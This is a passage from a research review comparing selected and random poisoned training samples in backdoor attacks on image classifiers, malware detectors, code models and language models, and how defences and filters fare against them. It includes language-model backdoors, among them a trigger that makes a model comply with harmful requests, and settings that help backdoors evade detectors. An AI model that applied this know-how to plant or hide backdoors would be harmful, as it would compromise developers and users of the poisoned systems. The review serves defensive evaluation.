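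Many of the defences that failed against selected poison had also failed against random poison. Neural Cleanse's anomaly index stayed between 0.71 and 1.44, below the threshold of 2, for all nine poisoned models, including the three with random poison. Nguyen and colleagues tested STRIP only with SIG, and it found similar entropy for clean and triggered inputs under every kind of selection. Because random poison also escaped detection, these tests could not show that selection helps poison evade these detectors.

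Selected samples are no harder to detect than random ones, but they do more damage when a detector misses them. If it misses 250 random BadNets images, the backdoor works about 31% of the time, compared with 86% for 250 selected images.

Randomly chosen poisoned samples can also combine a high success rate with resistance to defences. In *Checkerboard* (2026), Yang, Huang and colleagues derive a faint, fixed clean-label trigger mathematically instead of optimising it on data, and they pick the images to poison uniformly at random. Poisoning twenty CIFAR-10 images gave a success rate of up to 95.7%. They tested the attack against 19 defences, and none consistently removed the backdoor without making the model much less useful. Careful sample selection therefore can't explain why these defences failed.

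A later defence does better against selected poison by starting with more information. SAGE, which Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, introduce, needs a small set of training samples that an expert has verified as clean or poisoned. It compares every other sample with this set, using a network trained on a separate dataset to make similar images lie close together. With gⱼ equal to 1 for a verified poisoned sample and 0 for a verified clean one, the suspicion score of sample i is

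Σⱼ exp(τ × similarity(i, j)) × gⱼ / Σⱼ exp(τ × similarity(i, j))

The score is an average of the expert's verdicts, weighted towards the most similar samples. A larger τ gives those samples more weight. SAGE doesn't train a classifier on the verified set, so it avoids fitting a complicated model to a few dozen examples.

Han and colleagues tested SAGE against Narcissus and three versions of Nguyen and colleagues' attack. SAGE was the only defence that suppressed these attacks without discarding too much data. Another defence achieved much lower attack success, but it removed so many images that the final model's accuracy fell below 50%. Discarding half the dataset has the same problem, since any detector can catch more poisoned samples if the defender is willing to lose more clean ones.

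The first poisoned examples, which SAGE needs to start from, are hard to find. Han and colleagues cite a study in which professional inspectors missed over 86% of poisoned images that had altered features but correct labels. SAGE therefore suits a defender who has already uncovered part of an attack, for example during an investigation, better than one who only suspects an attack.

### What repair left behind

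Nguyen and colleagues also measured attack success after four defences that aim to produce a safe model. They don't state the poisoning rate for these tests, so it's unclear which undefended result to compare them with. The table therefore gives the surviving share of attack success for poisoning rates of both 5% and 10% of the target class. In each of the last two columns, the first number is for random images and the second for the neighbour rule.

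| Trigger and defence | Success after defence, random | Success after defence, neighbour rule | Surviving shares if 5% of the class was poisoned | Surviving shares if 10% was poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, ABL | 16.6% | 68.0% | 0.54, 0.79 | 0.37, 0.74 |
| BadNets, CLP | 13.1% | 85.8% | 0.42, 1.00 | 0.29, 0.94 |
| BadNets, FT-SAM | 31.5% | 74.1% | 1.02, 0.86 | 0.70, 0.81 |
| BadNets, RNP | 20.7% | 23.1% | 0.67, 0.27 | 0.46, 0.25 |
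| Blended, ABL | 28.8% | 35.5% | 0.99, 0.80 | 0.77, 0.67 |
| Blended, CLP | 28.9% | 49.3% | 1.00, 1.11 | 0.77, 0.93 |
| Blended, FT-SAM | 31.4% | 39.7% | 1.08, 0.89 | 0.84, 0.75 |
| Blended, RNP | 42.6% | 52.4% | 1.47, 1.17 | 1.13, 0.99 |
| SIG, FT-SAM | 54.9% | 71.9% | 1.09, 0.94 | 0.91, 0.89 |
| SIG, RNP | 60.6% | 69.1% | 1.21, 0.91 | 1.00, 0.86 |

The selected attack succeeded more often after the defence in all ten cases. Its surviving share was higher in only three of them if the poisoning rate was 5%, and in four if it was 10%. At 20%, the other rate in the study's main experiments, it would be higher in six. For most of these defences, selected poison again did better mainly because the attack was stronger to begin with.

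The results for CLP with both triggers, and for ABL with BadNets, suggest that selected attacks survive better than random ones at all three poisoning rates. But the ABL result could also be explained by the selected attack being stronger before the defence was applied. At a 10% poisoning rate, ABL divided the odds of a successful random attack by about four. Dividing the selected attack's odds by the same factor gives a success rate of 73%, close to the actual 68%. The same calculation for CLP gives 67%, well below the actual 86%.

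CLP was also the exception in Zhu, Zhang and colleagues' tests, although their method, LPS, tends to choose clear pictures and changed most of the labels. As in the earlier tests, CLP left the models trained on selected samples with slightly higher clean accuracy, 94.0% against 93.6% for BadNets and 94.2% against 93.5% for Blended. This again suggests that CLP pruned these models less because its cut-off is fixed.

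RNP had the opposite effect on BadNets. It cut the selected attack's success to 23.1%, close to the 20.7% for randomly chosen images, which removed almost all the advantage of selection. But it also lowered clean accuracy to between 86% and 88%. ABL left clean accuracy between 79% and 84%, which few users would accept.

### Selection combined with trigger design

*A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-Only Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks* combines sample selection with changes to the trigger. One selection rule favours images that a model often forgets and confuses with various other classes. Another favours images where the trigger is hard for a person to see. The attack also shifts more of the trigger pattern into the image's blue channel, because human eyes are less sensitive to blue.

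The main defence test poisoned 3% of CIFAR-10 (1,500 images, or 30% of the target class). The table gives attack success for images chosen at random, images chosen by the forgetting-and-variety rule, and images chosen by that rule and given the changed trigger. Feature shift tuning repairs the model by fine-tuning it.

| Defence | BadNets, random | BadNets, selection | BadNets, selection and trigger | Blended, random | Blended, selection | Blended, selection and trigger |
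|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 56.2% | 87.5% | 57.6% | 77.9% | 97.1% |
| ABL | 0% | 14.0% | 1.6% | 15.1% | 3.9% | 1.8% |
| Activation clustering | 18.0% | 47.7% | 68.0% | 52.4% | 76.9% | 93.9% |
| Fine-pruning | 14.4% | 36.5% | 51.2% | 39.8% | 64.3% | 98.5% |
| I-BAU | 8.0% | 27.9% | 14.8% | 28.3% | 20.0% | 46.1% |
| Neural Cleanse | 18.8% | 56.2% | 81.2% | 57.6% | 77.9% | 96.0% |
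| RNP | 10.5% | 36.3% | 47.6% | 27.1% | 36.1% | 97.3% |
| Feature shift tuning | 22.0% | 62.4% | 86.4% | 42.8% | 69.5% | 90.9% |

Selection alone raised attack success after the defence in twelve of the fourteen cases. The share of attack success that survived the defence rose in six cases, fell in six and stayed the same in two. These results show no general sign of evasion, and they don't include how much poison activation clustering caught. Activation clustering hardly reduced the success of either random attack, so it was already failing without selection.

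ABL cut the success rates of the strongest versions of both attacks to below 2%. The number of poisoned images probably helped, because with 1,500 of them, all 500 images that ABL normally isolates could be poisoned. The results don't include accuracy on clean images, so they don't show whether ABL reduced it.

The random baseline is also unstable. In another of the paper's experiments, the ordinary BadNets attack succeeded 34.1% of the time with 2.5% of the dataset poisoned, but here it succeeded only 18.8% of the time with 3% poisoned. More poison should not weaken an attack this much, so part of the apparent gain from selection may come from a random set that happened to be unusually weak.

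A further test with SIG is more informative because the original and improved attacks were almost equally strong, with success rates of 94% and 97% to 98% without a defence. ABL and RNP reduced both rates to 0.4% or less. After fine-pruning, the original attack succeeded 61.6% of the time and the improved one 88.4%. The small difference in initial strength accounts for most of this gap, because the improved attack would still have succeeded 83% of the time if fine-pruning had cut both attacks' odds of success by the same factor. After I-BAU, the original attack succeeded 8.9% of the time. The same calculation predicts 17% for the improved attack, but its actual rate was 42.4%. The improved attack therefore probably resisted I-BAU better, but the test doesn't separate the effect of the choice of images from that of the other changes.

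Hard images don't strengthen every kind of backdoor. When the same researchers changed the labels of 0.05% of the images in CIFAR-100, BadNets succeeded 69.3% of the time with random images and 7.0% with the most-forgotten ones. Adding the variety rule raised this to 27.6%. They argue that an ordinary cat image labelled "airplane" already forces the model to rely on the trigger, while an ambiguous image makes the wrong label easier to explain without it. He et al. used that weaker reliance to hide dirty-label poison near the decision boundary.

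## Do the results hold for malware, code and language models?

Most of the evidence on selected poisoned samples comes from small image classifiers, where the trigger is a visual pattern and each class contains hundreds or thousands of pictures. Researchers have since tried sample selection on malware detectors, code models and language models. Most of their results show that selection can make an attack much stronger. Only the malware experiments also measure whether a detector catches fewer of the selected samples.

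### Malware: choosing the files and choosing the trigger

Many malware detectors represent each file as a long list of numbers, called features, and use these to classify it. In *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) attacked such detectors built from decision trees. The attacker takes harmless files, sets certain features to fixed values and keeps the correct label, "benign". A classifier trained on these files may learn to treat those values as a sign that a file is harmless, and let through malware that has them.

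The attacker has to decide which features to change, which values to give them and which files to poison. Utomo and colleagues kept the features fixed, at 17 for one dataset (EMBER 2018) and 19 for another (Windows files from EMBER 2024). They combined eight rules for choosing the values with two ways of choosing the files. One took harmless files at random, and the other took the harmless files that most resembled malware. Comparing these two selection methods under the same value rule isolates the effect of sample selection.

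The table gives results with 1% poison for three of the eight value rules and the average of all eight. The detector is Isolation Forest, which splits the data at random and flags records that are isolated after only a few splits. Utomo and colleagues set its expected outlier rate to 2%, so flagging that share of records at random would catch about 2% of the poison.

| Dataset and trigger values | Attack success, random files | Attack success, malware-like files | Poison caught, random files | Poison caught, malware-like files |
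|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, rarest values | 77.7% | 97.9% | 100% | 100% |
| 2018, low-influence values that occur together | 28.8% | 79.3% | 3.6% | 1.1% |
| 2018, values at the 95th percentile | 45.6% | 93.7% | 26.3% | 6.3% |
| 2018, average of eight rules | 51.2% | 85.4% | 52.2% | 49.5% |
| 2024, rarest values | 15.7% | 99.1% | 100% | 100% |
| 2024, low-influence values that occur together | 11.4% | 98.9% | 2.8% | 10.3% |
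| 2024, values at the 95th percentile | 9.7% | 92.7% | 22.8% | 29.1% |
| 2024, average of eight rules | 11.9% | 89.8% | 51.1% | 52.5% |

Choosing harmless files that resemble malware raised attack success under every rule for setting the trigger values, and on the 2024 data the average rose from 12% to 90%. This fits the earlier results for clean-label attacks on images, since such files are hard to classify correctly. Selection hardly changed the average share of poison that the detector caught. With trigger values at the 95th percentile, it made the poison harder to catch in the 2018 data but slightly easier in the 2024 data. The rule for setting the trigger values affected detection far more, with the detector catching anywhere from none of the poison to all of it.

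This is good evidence that sample selection can strengthen an attack without hiding it, because the amount of poison and the trigger stayed the same. But it applies only to a detector that examines the files' features rather than what the classifier has learned. Isolation Forest used 32 features, probably including many of the 17 or 19 that the trigger overwrites. The trigger gives those features the same values in every poisoned file, so the choice of original files may make little difference to the detector. The experiment therefore doesn't test He and colleagues' claim that samples near the decision boundary blend in within a neural network's latent space.

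Utomo and colleagues also tested spectral signatures and HDBSCAN, a clustering method, but give figures only for malware-like files. Spectral signatures caught 59% to 98% of the poisoned files when the trigger values were chosen by the two most conspicuous rules, and 1% to 10% when they were chosen by the two rules that best combined strength and concealment. HDBSCAN caught 64% to 77% and 27% to 44%, respectively. The choice of trigger values therefore affected all three detectors, but it is unknown whether the choice of files affected spectral signatures or HDBSCAN.

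The published results don't include false positive rates or attack success after removing the flagged files and retraining. An attack that succeeds 99% of the time without a defence should fail if the detector removes all of its poison, while a weaker attack may be largely unaffected. Utomo and colleagues also changed only the lists of features and didn't check that real programs with those values would still run.

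### Code: selection signals that stop working

Poisoned code has to compile and behave as before, or automated checks may reject it. In *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring*, Lee, Tsai and colleagues (2026) used triggers that meet these conditions, such as a statement that never runs, a renamed function or a number rewritten as a longer sum. They attacked CodeBERT, a model pretrained on code and text, in three tasks: finding defects, recognising functions that do the same thing (clones) and repairing bugs.

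Several signals that identify useful images are of little use for code. HFE measures fine visual detail, which has no obvious equivalent in a sequence of separate code tokens. Forgetting events do occur with code, but there were too few to rank the candidates. In Xia and colleagues' image experiment, the network forgot 16.9% of the poisoned samples at least twice. In the code experiments, the model forgot at most 4.8% of them twice and none three times. When the trigger was a renamed function, the model never forgot 96.4% of them.

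Lee and colleagues attribute the weak forgetting signal to short training. Xia and colleagues trained their image network for 60 epochs, whereas a pretrained code model needs only three to five, which leaves little time for forgetting. By that reasoning, the signal should also be weak in an image model that is fine-tuned only briefly.

Other signals failed only with certain triggers. Rewriting one number changes every sample's representation by about the same small amount, so PFS can't distinguish between them. In clone detection, the RD score ranks highest the pairs that the model already confidently classifies as clones, and the code in these pairs conflicts with the attacker's "not a clone" label.

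Lee and colleagues' own method, TNCS, compares a triggered sample with a version in which neutral code or mask symbols replace the trigger. With p for the probability that the attacker's surrogate model gives to the target label, the score is

| log p(target, given the triggered code) − log p(target, given the neutralised code) |

A high score means the trigger, not the rest of the program, changes the model's answer. The table shows attack success in clone detection at the lowest poisoning rate tested for each trigger.

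| Trigger and number of poisoned pairs | No poison | Random | RD | PFS | TNCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted conditional statement, 80 | 8.2% | 60.2% | 36.3% | 99.3% | 93.6% |
| Renamed function, 56 | 8.0% | 22.7% | 8.1% | 62.9% | 77.5% |
| Rewritten number, 136 | 8.0% | 38.9% | 8.5% | 8.2% | 86.9% |

Random choice was very unreliable, with standard deviations between 31 and 43 percentage points over five runs. TNCS was the only method that worked with all five triggers in this task, although PFS did better with some of them. In defect detection, an unpoisoned model already gave the target label to 51% to 63% of triggered programs, so the success rates there overstate the effect of poisoning. With about 21 poisoned programs and an inserted conditional statement, TNCS reached 70.7%, compared with 60.6% for random choice and 56.7% without poison.

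Lee and colleagues did not test any defences. They expect selection to help attackers by letting them poison fewer samples, but say their experiments don't show whether a selected sample is harder to detect than a random one at the same poisoning rate.

### Language-model detectors that do well on benchmarks

Research on language models has tested detectors more directly, but with randomly chosen poisoned samples. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, studied three detectors that inspect a trained text classifier. PICCOLO and DBS try to reconstruct a trigger, much as Neural Cleanse does for images. Meta Classifier learns to recognise backdoored models from statistics of their weights. On a standard benchmark, PICCOLO found 81% of the backdoored models, while DBS and Meta Classifier each found 69%.

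Yan and colleagues then varied the poisoning rate, the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) and the number of epochs. Their "moderate" setting used a 3% poisoning rate and stopped training once the attack reached 70% success. The "conservative" setting used a 0.5% poisoning rate and half the moderate learning rate, with the same stopping rule. The "aggressive" setting used a 3% poisoning rate, five times the moderate learning rate and 200 epochs.

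Tests on RoBERTa-Base, a widely used text model, compared these settings across two datasets, three kinds of trigger and the three detectors. Conservative and aggressive training each made the backdoor harder to detect in 12 of the 18 combinations. The table shows the share of backdoored models detected in further tests with three other models.

| Model and detector | Moderate | Conservative | Aggressive |
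|---|---|---|---|
| Electra-Base, DBS | 55% | 17% | 48% |
| Electra-Base, PICCOLO | 100% | 22% | 20% |
| Electra-Base, Meta Classifier | 35% | 0% | 0% |
| RoBERTa-Large, DBS | 44% | 21% | 47% |
| RoBERTa-Large, PICCOLO | 62% | 37% | 57% |
| RoBERTa-Large, Meta Classifier | 100% | 89% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Meta Classifier | 77% | 17% | 7% |

Conservative and aggressive training defeat the search for a trigger in different ways. After conservative training, the backdoor works, but the model has learned it only weakly. In one case examined by Yan and colleagues, the loss at the true trigger was about 5.0, compared with 0.6 after moderate training, so a detector could find the trigger and still reject it. After aggressive training, the model responds to the exact trigger but not to near misses. The search has little to guide it because it uses the model's responses to near misses to move towards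 the trigger.

The aggressive results complicate the earlier argument that a backdoor is easier to find when the model responds more strongly to the trigger. That argument assumes the detector can locate the trigger or something close to it. If carefully selected samples made a model learn the trigger more precisely, they might make that search harder while also strengthening the attack.

The attacker here controls the whole training process and publishes the finished model. An attacker who only contributes data could change the poisoning rate but not the learning rate or the number of epochs. Conservative training changed both the poisoning rate and the learning rate, and usually stopped at a different point, so the results don't show how much of the drop came from the lower poisoning rate.

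### Why the number of poisoned documents matters

Language models learn from so much text that even a small percentage of poison can mean a large number of documents. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words), 0.1% is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents at the average length of the poisoned documents in the study described next. If attackers needed to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, larger models would be harder to poison.

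*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and universities trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 training tokens per parameter in the main tests. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text and trained three models for each set-up, 72 in all. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

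The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not dilute the poisoned documents enough to stop the attack.

The number of poisoned samples also mattered much more than their percentage in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. With the number of poisoned samples fixed, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples had little effect on attack success. A separate test, in which the trigger made a model switch from English to German, gave the same result. In that test, putting many poisoned samples into the same training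 step made each one less effective, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate steps to learn the trigger.

This means the number of poisoned documents that get past a data filter matters more than the percentage. If there are 250 and the filter catches 150, the remaining 100 are too few for the attack that Souly and colleagues tested. If there are 2,500, the filter has to catch 96% to leave the same number. Adding more clean text doesn't lower either requirement.

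False alarms grow with the dataset. Suppose an average document has 1,000 tokens and a filter wrongly flags 0.1% of clean documents. The smallest model's training text would contain 12 million documents and produce about 12,000 false alarms, while the largest model's would contain 260 million and produce about 260,000. Even if the filter caught all 250 poisoned documents, they would make up about 2% of the flagged documents for the smallest model and 0.1% for the largest. As with the 20-image attack on CIFAR-10, the defender could still delete everything flagged, because that would remove only about 0.1% of the documents.

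Poisoned documents are also harder to detect as a group if their number stays constant while the dataset grows. In Tran and colleagues' guarantee for spectral signatures, the required squared distance between poisoned and clean samples is inversely proportional to the poisoned fraction e. Pretraining text has no class labels to split it by, so e would be a fraction of the whole dataset. Going from 12 billion to 260 billion tokens with the same 250 documents makes e about 22 times smaller and the required distance about 4.7 times larger. A detector that works on a small dataset with 1% poison could therefore fail on a large one that contains the same poisoned documents.

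Anthropic describes the 250-document result as applying to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour, so it is not a universal threshold. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether such a backdoor survives the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had inserted the poison. The count also covers only documents that reach the model. An attacker may need to plant more on the web, because some will be lost during collection and filtering. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) proposes a way to measure how much planted text survives.

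### Filters and selected poison

Ordinary quality filters seem to offer little protection. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) compared how often published collections of poisoned text and their clean counterparts passed the filters that developers use to prepare training data. The collections included backdoored film or product-style reviews and poisoned examples for a code-completion model. The pass rates never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points. A filter that measures text predictability removed slightly more of the backdoored reviews, whose trigger was a rare word, but published filtering pipelines omit that filter.

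Filters built to find unusual text did no better in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), which examined poison meant to make a fine-tuned model leak private training data. The study tested three anomaly detectors and a language model that judged quality. Most configurations found none of the poisoned examples, which resembled ordinary questions and answers on the same subject. Neither study compared selected poison with random poison, so these failures don't show whether selection makes poison harder to detect.

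As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have tested whether selected poison evades a language-model defence more often than random poison does. Muhamed and colleagues found that attack success on LLaMA-3-8B depends heavily on which examples the attacker uses, but they did not test their selected sets against active defences. Their method, SAILS, trains a small model to predict how well a whole set of examples will work, then checks the most promising sets by fine-tuning on them. In tests with two to five poisoned examples, it averaged 77% success over three tasks, compared with 24% for random sets and 56% for the best of 1,500 random sets.

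The amount of clean data can still matter when there are so few poisoned examples. When Muhamed and colleagues doubled the clean data without changing the selected sets, attack success fell to zero under their usual training method, which uses all the data in every step. Under the more common small-batch training, attack success still reached up to 71% in some runs. Souly and colleagues' finding that attacks need a near-constant number of poisoned examples may therefore not extend to attacks that barely have enough poison to work.

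Small selected sets may also fail if a detector finds only some of their examples. In one task, Muhamed and colleagues built a set by repeatedly adding whichever example helped the attack most. The attack's success rate was 0% with two examples, 33% with three and 76% with four. A filter could therefore stop this attack by catching only the last two examples added, though catching a different two might not be enough.

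## What a fair test of selected poison against defences requires

A test has to rule out extra attack strength and luck before it can show that selection helps poison get past a defence. Most attack papers compare selected and random samples at the same poisoning rate, so the selected attack is usually stronger before any defence is applied. Most defence papers don't use selected samples.

### How researchers usually test defences

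Abad and colleagues reviewed how 183 defence papers from 2018 to 2025 tested their methods. About 73% relied on CIFAR-10 or MNIST (a set of handwritten digits), while only about a fifth used the full ImageNet. About 58% considered an attacker who knows the defence, and only about 5% reported the defence's running time. The five most common attacks all date from 2021 or earlier, before Xia and colleagues published their selection method.

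They then ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own with five attacks, three datasets, four network architectures and 15 or 16 defences (the paper gives both numbers). The successful runs alone took over 170 days of computing time. They kept every defence at its default settings. They consider this the only fair and realistic choice, but accept that it probably made some defences look worse than they are.

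The results depended heavily on the dataset. On ImageNet, the only defence that worked was Meta-Sift, which picks out a subset of the data that is probably clean. It cut attack success to 1% or less and kept clean accuracy between about 66% and 80%. But on CIFAR-100, Meta-Sift left an average clean accuracy of 12.6% even when the data contained no poison, and I-BAU left 39.6%. A test of selection should therefore first check that the defence can stop random poison on the chosen dataset without ruining the model.

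Abad and colleagues also measured how consistent each defence was across datasets. With Aᵢ for attack success on dataset i and Ā for the average over the three datasets, the score for one experiment is

(1/3) × Σᵢ |Aᵢ − Ā|

A low score means that attack success under the defence is about the same everywhere. Three defences scored close to zero, but on ImageNet two of them reduced clean accuracy to almost nothing and the third failed completely.

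One study repeated a single BadNets experiment ten times. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but attack success varied widely for more than half of them. The study therefore recommends repeating runs and reporting a measure of spread. It also recommends reporting running time and the effect on unpoisoned data, tuning all the defences with equal effort, and testing each defence against an attacker who knows it.

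None of the eleven numbered recommendations concerns how the attacker chooses samples. The experiments varied the dataset, architecture, trigger and poisoning rate, but not sample selection.

The first version of BackdoorBench, from 2022, didn't vary the selection rule either. Wu and colleagues tested eight attacks against nine defences with five poisoning rates, five models and four datasets, for a total of 8,000 evaluations. Their expanded version compared selection rules, but only on models without a defence.

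### Which recent defences have faced selected poison

The table covers five defences from 2025 and 2026.

| Defence | Tested against selected poison? | Test with an attacker who knows the defence |
|---|---|---|
| SCR | No selection method among its twelve attacks | Yes |
| HARVEY | No, images chosen at random | Yes, with many copies of one clean image |
| Decoy shortcut | Unclear | Yes, with specially optimised triggers |
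| Coreset selection | Yes, with one rule of the researchers' own | Yes, including the selection test |
| SAGE | Yes, with three versions of a published method | Discussed but not run |

Two of the five therefore clearly tested selected poison. The decoy-shortcut paper is hard to classify. Zhu and colleagues write that they chose the poisoned samples at random. But they also say they followed each attack's released code, and one of their ten attacks comes from *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-Only Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks*, which proposes selection rules. Their defence cut the success of all ten attacks to around 1% or less on CIFAR-10.

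TaCT, an attack that poisons images from particular classes, was the closest SCR came to a test against selected poison. Yang and colleagues found 99.8% of its poisoned samples on CIFAR-10, but also flagged 5.9% of the clean images, more than for any other attack on that dataset. Choosing a class is a crude form of selection, since it doesn't favour any image within the class.

SAGE provides the most detailed results. Han and colleagues poisoned 500 CIFAR-10 images using Nguyen and colleagues' selection method with three triggers, and gave SAGE 22 verified examples, two of them poisoned. The table shows average attack success over ten runs. Confusion training, a rival detector, adds mislabelled clean samples so that the model can fit little except the poison. FLARE looks for unusual activations across all network layers.

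| Trigger | No defence | SAGE | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | Confusion training | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 89.7% | 27.2% | 89.2% | 89.6% | 80.7% | 7.0% |
| Blended | 93.8% | 46.2% | 93.8% | 56.1% | 56.8% | 10.2% |
| SIG | 93.7% | 34.0% | 93.8% | 76.1% | 76.1% | 7.2% |

FLARE's low figures came with a clean accuracy of only 46% to 55%, while SAGE kept it at 94% or higher. But selected poison with the Blended trigger still worked almost half the time after SAGE.

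These results can't show whether selection helped the poison evade any of the defences, because Han and colleagues didn't run the same attacks with randomly chosen images. Nguyen and colleagues did, but their results aren't a suitable substitute. Their selected Blended attack succeeded 52.9% of the time without a defence, compared with 93.8% in Han and colleagues' tests, although both studies report poisoning a tenth of the target class. Han and colleagues also report how many poisoned samples SAGE found, but only for attacks without a trigger.

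The two verified poisoned examples that SAGE uses would be harder to find in a smaller attack. If an expert checks CIFAR-10 images in random order and recognises poison on sight, finding two poisoned images takes about 200 checks on average when there are 500, but almost 4,800 when there are 20. A fair comparison between attacks of different sizes has to include these checks in the effort the defence requires.

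### Giving both attacks the same strength

A tester can make selected and random poisoning attacks equally strong by using fewer selected samples. The tester measures attack success without a defence for random and selected sets of several sizes, then chooses a size for each that gives the same average success rate. The tester then applies the same defence to both attacks. If the selected attack does better, a higher initial success rate can't be the reason.

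When the attacker used the victim's network and settings on CIFAR-10, Xia and colleagues' FUS method needed 47 to 75 selected samples to match every 100 random ones. Suppose a particular test needs 60. The two attacks then have the same strength, but they differ in both which images they poison and how many. The selected attack might evade a detector only because 60 samples form a smaller group than 100, in which case 60 random samples should evade it too.

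Adding sets of 60 random and 100 selected samples separates these explanations. The table uses invented numbers to show what each explanation predicts.

| Poison set | Success without a defence | After the defence, if selection only adds strength | After the defence, if small sets evade it | After the defence, if selected images evade it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 random | 80% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
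| 60 selected | 80% | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| 60 random | 65% | 16% | 33% | 16% |
| 100 selected | 88% | 22% | 22% | 44% |

Most papers compare sets of equal size, such as the two sets of 100. In that comparison, selection appears to raise success only from 20% to 22%, which would hide the advantage of a small set. Comparing only the two attacks of equal strength would show an advantage but not its cause. If the attack evades the defence because the set is small, selection still helps, because it lets the attacker reach 80% success with 60 images. But a better trigger that needed only 60 random images might help just as much.

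Boundary selection needs the opposite adjustment, because it weakened He and colleagues' BadNets attack without a defence. The tester would have to shrink the random set until its success fell to that of the boundary-selected set.

The attacks should be matched at a success rate well below 100%, where adding poisoned samples still clearly raises success. In Xia and colleagues' control test, doubling randomly chosen poison from 1.5% to 3% of the dataset raised success only from 93.2% to 96.3%. At that rate, an error of one percentage point in measured success would shift the amount of poison needed for a match by about 0.5% of the dataset, or roughly 250 images for CIFAR-10. Matching the attacks at 60% or 70% success would be more precise and would also reveal differences in strength that rates near 100% can hide.

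The tester can't simply reuse the 47-to-75 range either, because it compares the best runs of each method, whereas this test needs equal averages.

### Controls for chance and for careless defences

Each run should use a newly drawn random set and repeat the selection with a newly trained surrogate model. If attack success has a standard deviation of s in both groups and each group has n runs, the standard error of the difference between their averages is

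s × √(2/n)

In Zhu, Zhang and colleagues' tests of LPS, random attacks without a defence typically had standard deviations of four to seven percentage points. With a standard deviation of six points, the difference between two groups of three runs has a standard error of 4.9 points, so a ten-point gap is barely twice the error. Ten runs per group reduce the error to 2.7 points. The 23-image BadNets attack on Imagenette had a standard deviation of nearly 15 points, so ten runs per group would still leave an error of 6.7 points.

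A fair test also needs to compare detectors at the same false positive rate. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, the detector PSBD found every BadNets sample in CIFAR-10 but flagged 11.3% of the clean images. SPECTRE found 94.8% of the BadNets samples and flagged 0.05% of the clean images. Their true positive rates would be easier to compare if both detectors flagged, say, 1% of the clean images.

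The tester should also run the detector on the unpoisoned dataset and record how it ranks the images the attacker would select, because the detector may flag odd images even without a trigger. Such a detector might miss selected images that look ordinary.

Testers can also use unpoisoned data to measure how much a defence lowers accuracy. In Zhu and colleagues' tests with a small network on clean CIFAR-10, ABL and DBD lowered accuracy from 91% to about 70%, while the decoy shortcut lowered it to 90%. Repair methods with a fixed cut-off, such as CLP, need a further control. The tester could adjust the repair until each model has lost one percentage point of clean accuracy, then compare attack success.

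Yang and colleagues used another control that would suit this test. They removed as many images from each class as SCR had flagged, but chose them at random. After retraining, the average attack success rate was 94% on CIFAR-10, 67% on CIFAR-100 and 60% on Tiny ImageNet, compared with less than 1% after SCR. Discarding data alone therefore couldn't explain SCR's success. This control matters more for small selected sets, because losing a few samples by chance might weaken the attack.

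A modest version of the test is practical. Zhao and Wressnegger report that ordinary training on CIFAR-10 takes 0.52 hours on one graphics card, compared with 0.56 for ABL and 0.95 for HARVEY. Training on all four sets ten times with each method would take about 81 hours, plus the time needed to find the matching sizes. Adding DBD, at 19.25 hours per run, would take another 770 hours.

### Letting both sides adapt

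If only the attacker adapts, the attack may succeed by exploiting a blind spot that the defence's designers could easily correct. Such a test doesn't show whether selected poison is hard to stop when the defender expects it. If only the defender adapts, the attack may fail because it follows a rule that a real attacker would have changed.

Most adaptive tests in recent defence papers do not vary which images the attacker poisons. In the HARVEY test, the attacker copied one clean image many times so that the defence would mistake the copies for poison. Attack success stayed below 3%, although clean accuracy fell to between 88% and 92%. Zhu and colleagues optimised triggers so that the model's predictions on poisoned samples would remain uncertain, or so that the side branch would fail to learn those samples. Both attacks succeeded more than 99% of the time on the model used to design them,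 but no more than 0.01% of the time after the defence.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that the attacks failed because triggers optimised for one model work poorly on a newly trained one. A selection of images may transfer better between models. In He and colleagues' tests, two different networks agreed on 67 of the 100 images nearest the boundary. The decoy shortcut's success against optimised triggers therefore doesn't show that it would also stop attacks that use well-chosen images.

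Han and colleagues describe how an attacker could target SAGE by making the poisoned images more varied, since SAGE assumes that undiscovered poisoned samples resemble the verified ones. The added variety would somewhat weaken the effect of each image. This attack is worth testing because DFCS already chooses varied images, and the variety made its 20-image attack stronger.

The defender could adapt by ranking the images with the attacker's own selection signal and inspecting the highest-ranked ones first. Suppose the attacker draws 20 CIFAR-10 images at random from the 5,000 that rank highest. A defender with the same ranking needs to check about 540 of those 5,000 for a 90% chance of seeing at least one poisoned image. Without the ranking, the defender would need to check about 5,400 images from the whole dataset. Both figures assume that the defender recognises a poisoned image on sight,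 which is much more likely when the attacker has changed its label.

None of the five defences in the table uses the signal in this way. The coreset defence comes closest, because Zhao and Wressnegger tried several measures that attackers also use. They tested forgetting events and various measures of uncertainty before settling on cumulative entropy, but they used these measures to decide which samples to keep. A coreset made of the most-forgotten samples could include the images that FUS tends to select for poisoning. The paper's adaptive test covered only images with high entropy, so the defence would have to be run against FUS to show whether cumulative entropy avoids this problem.

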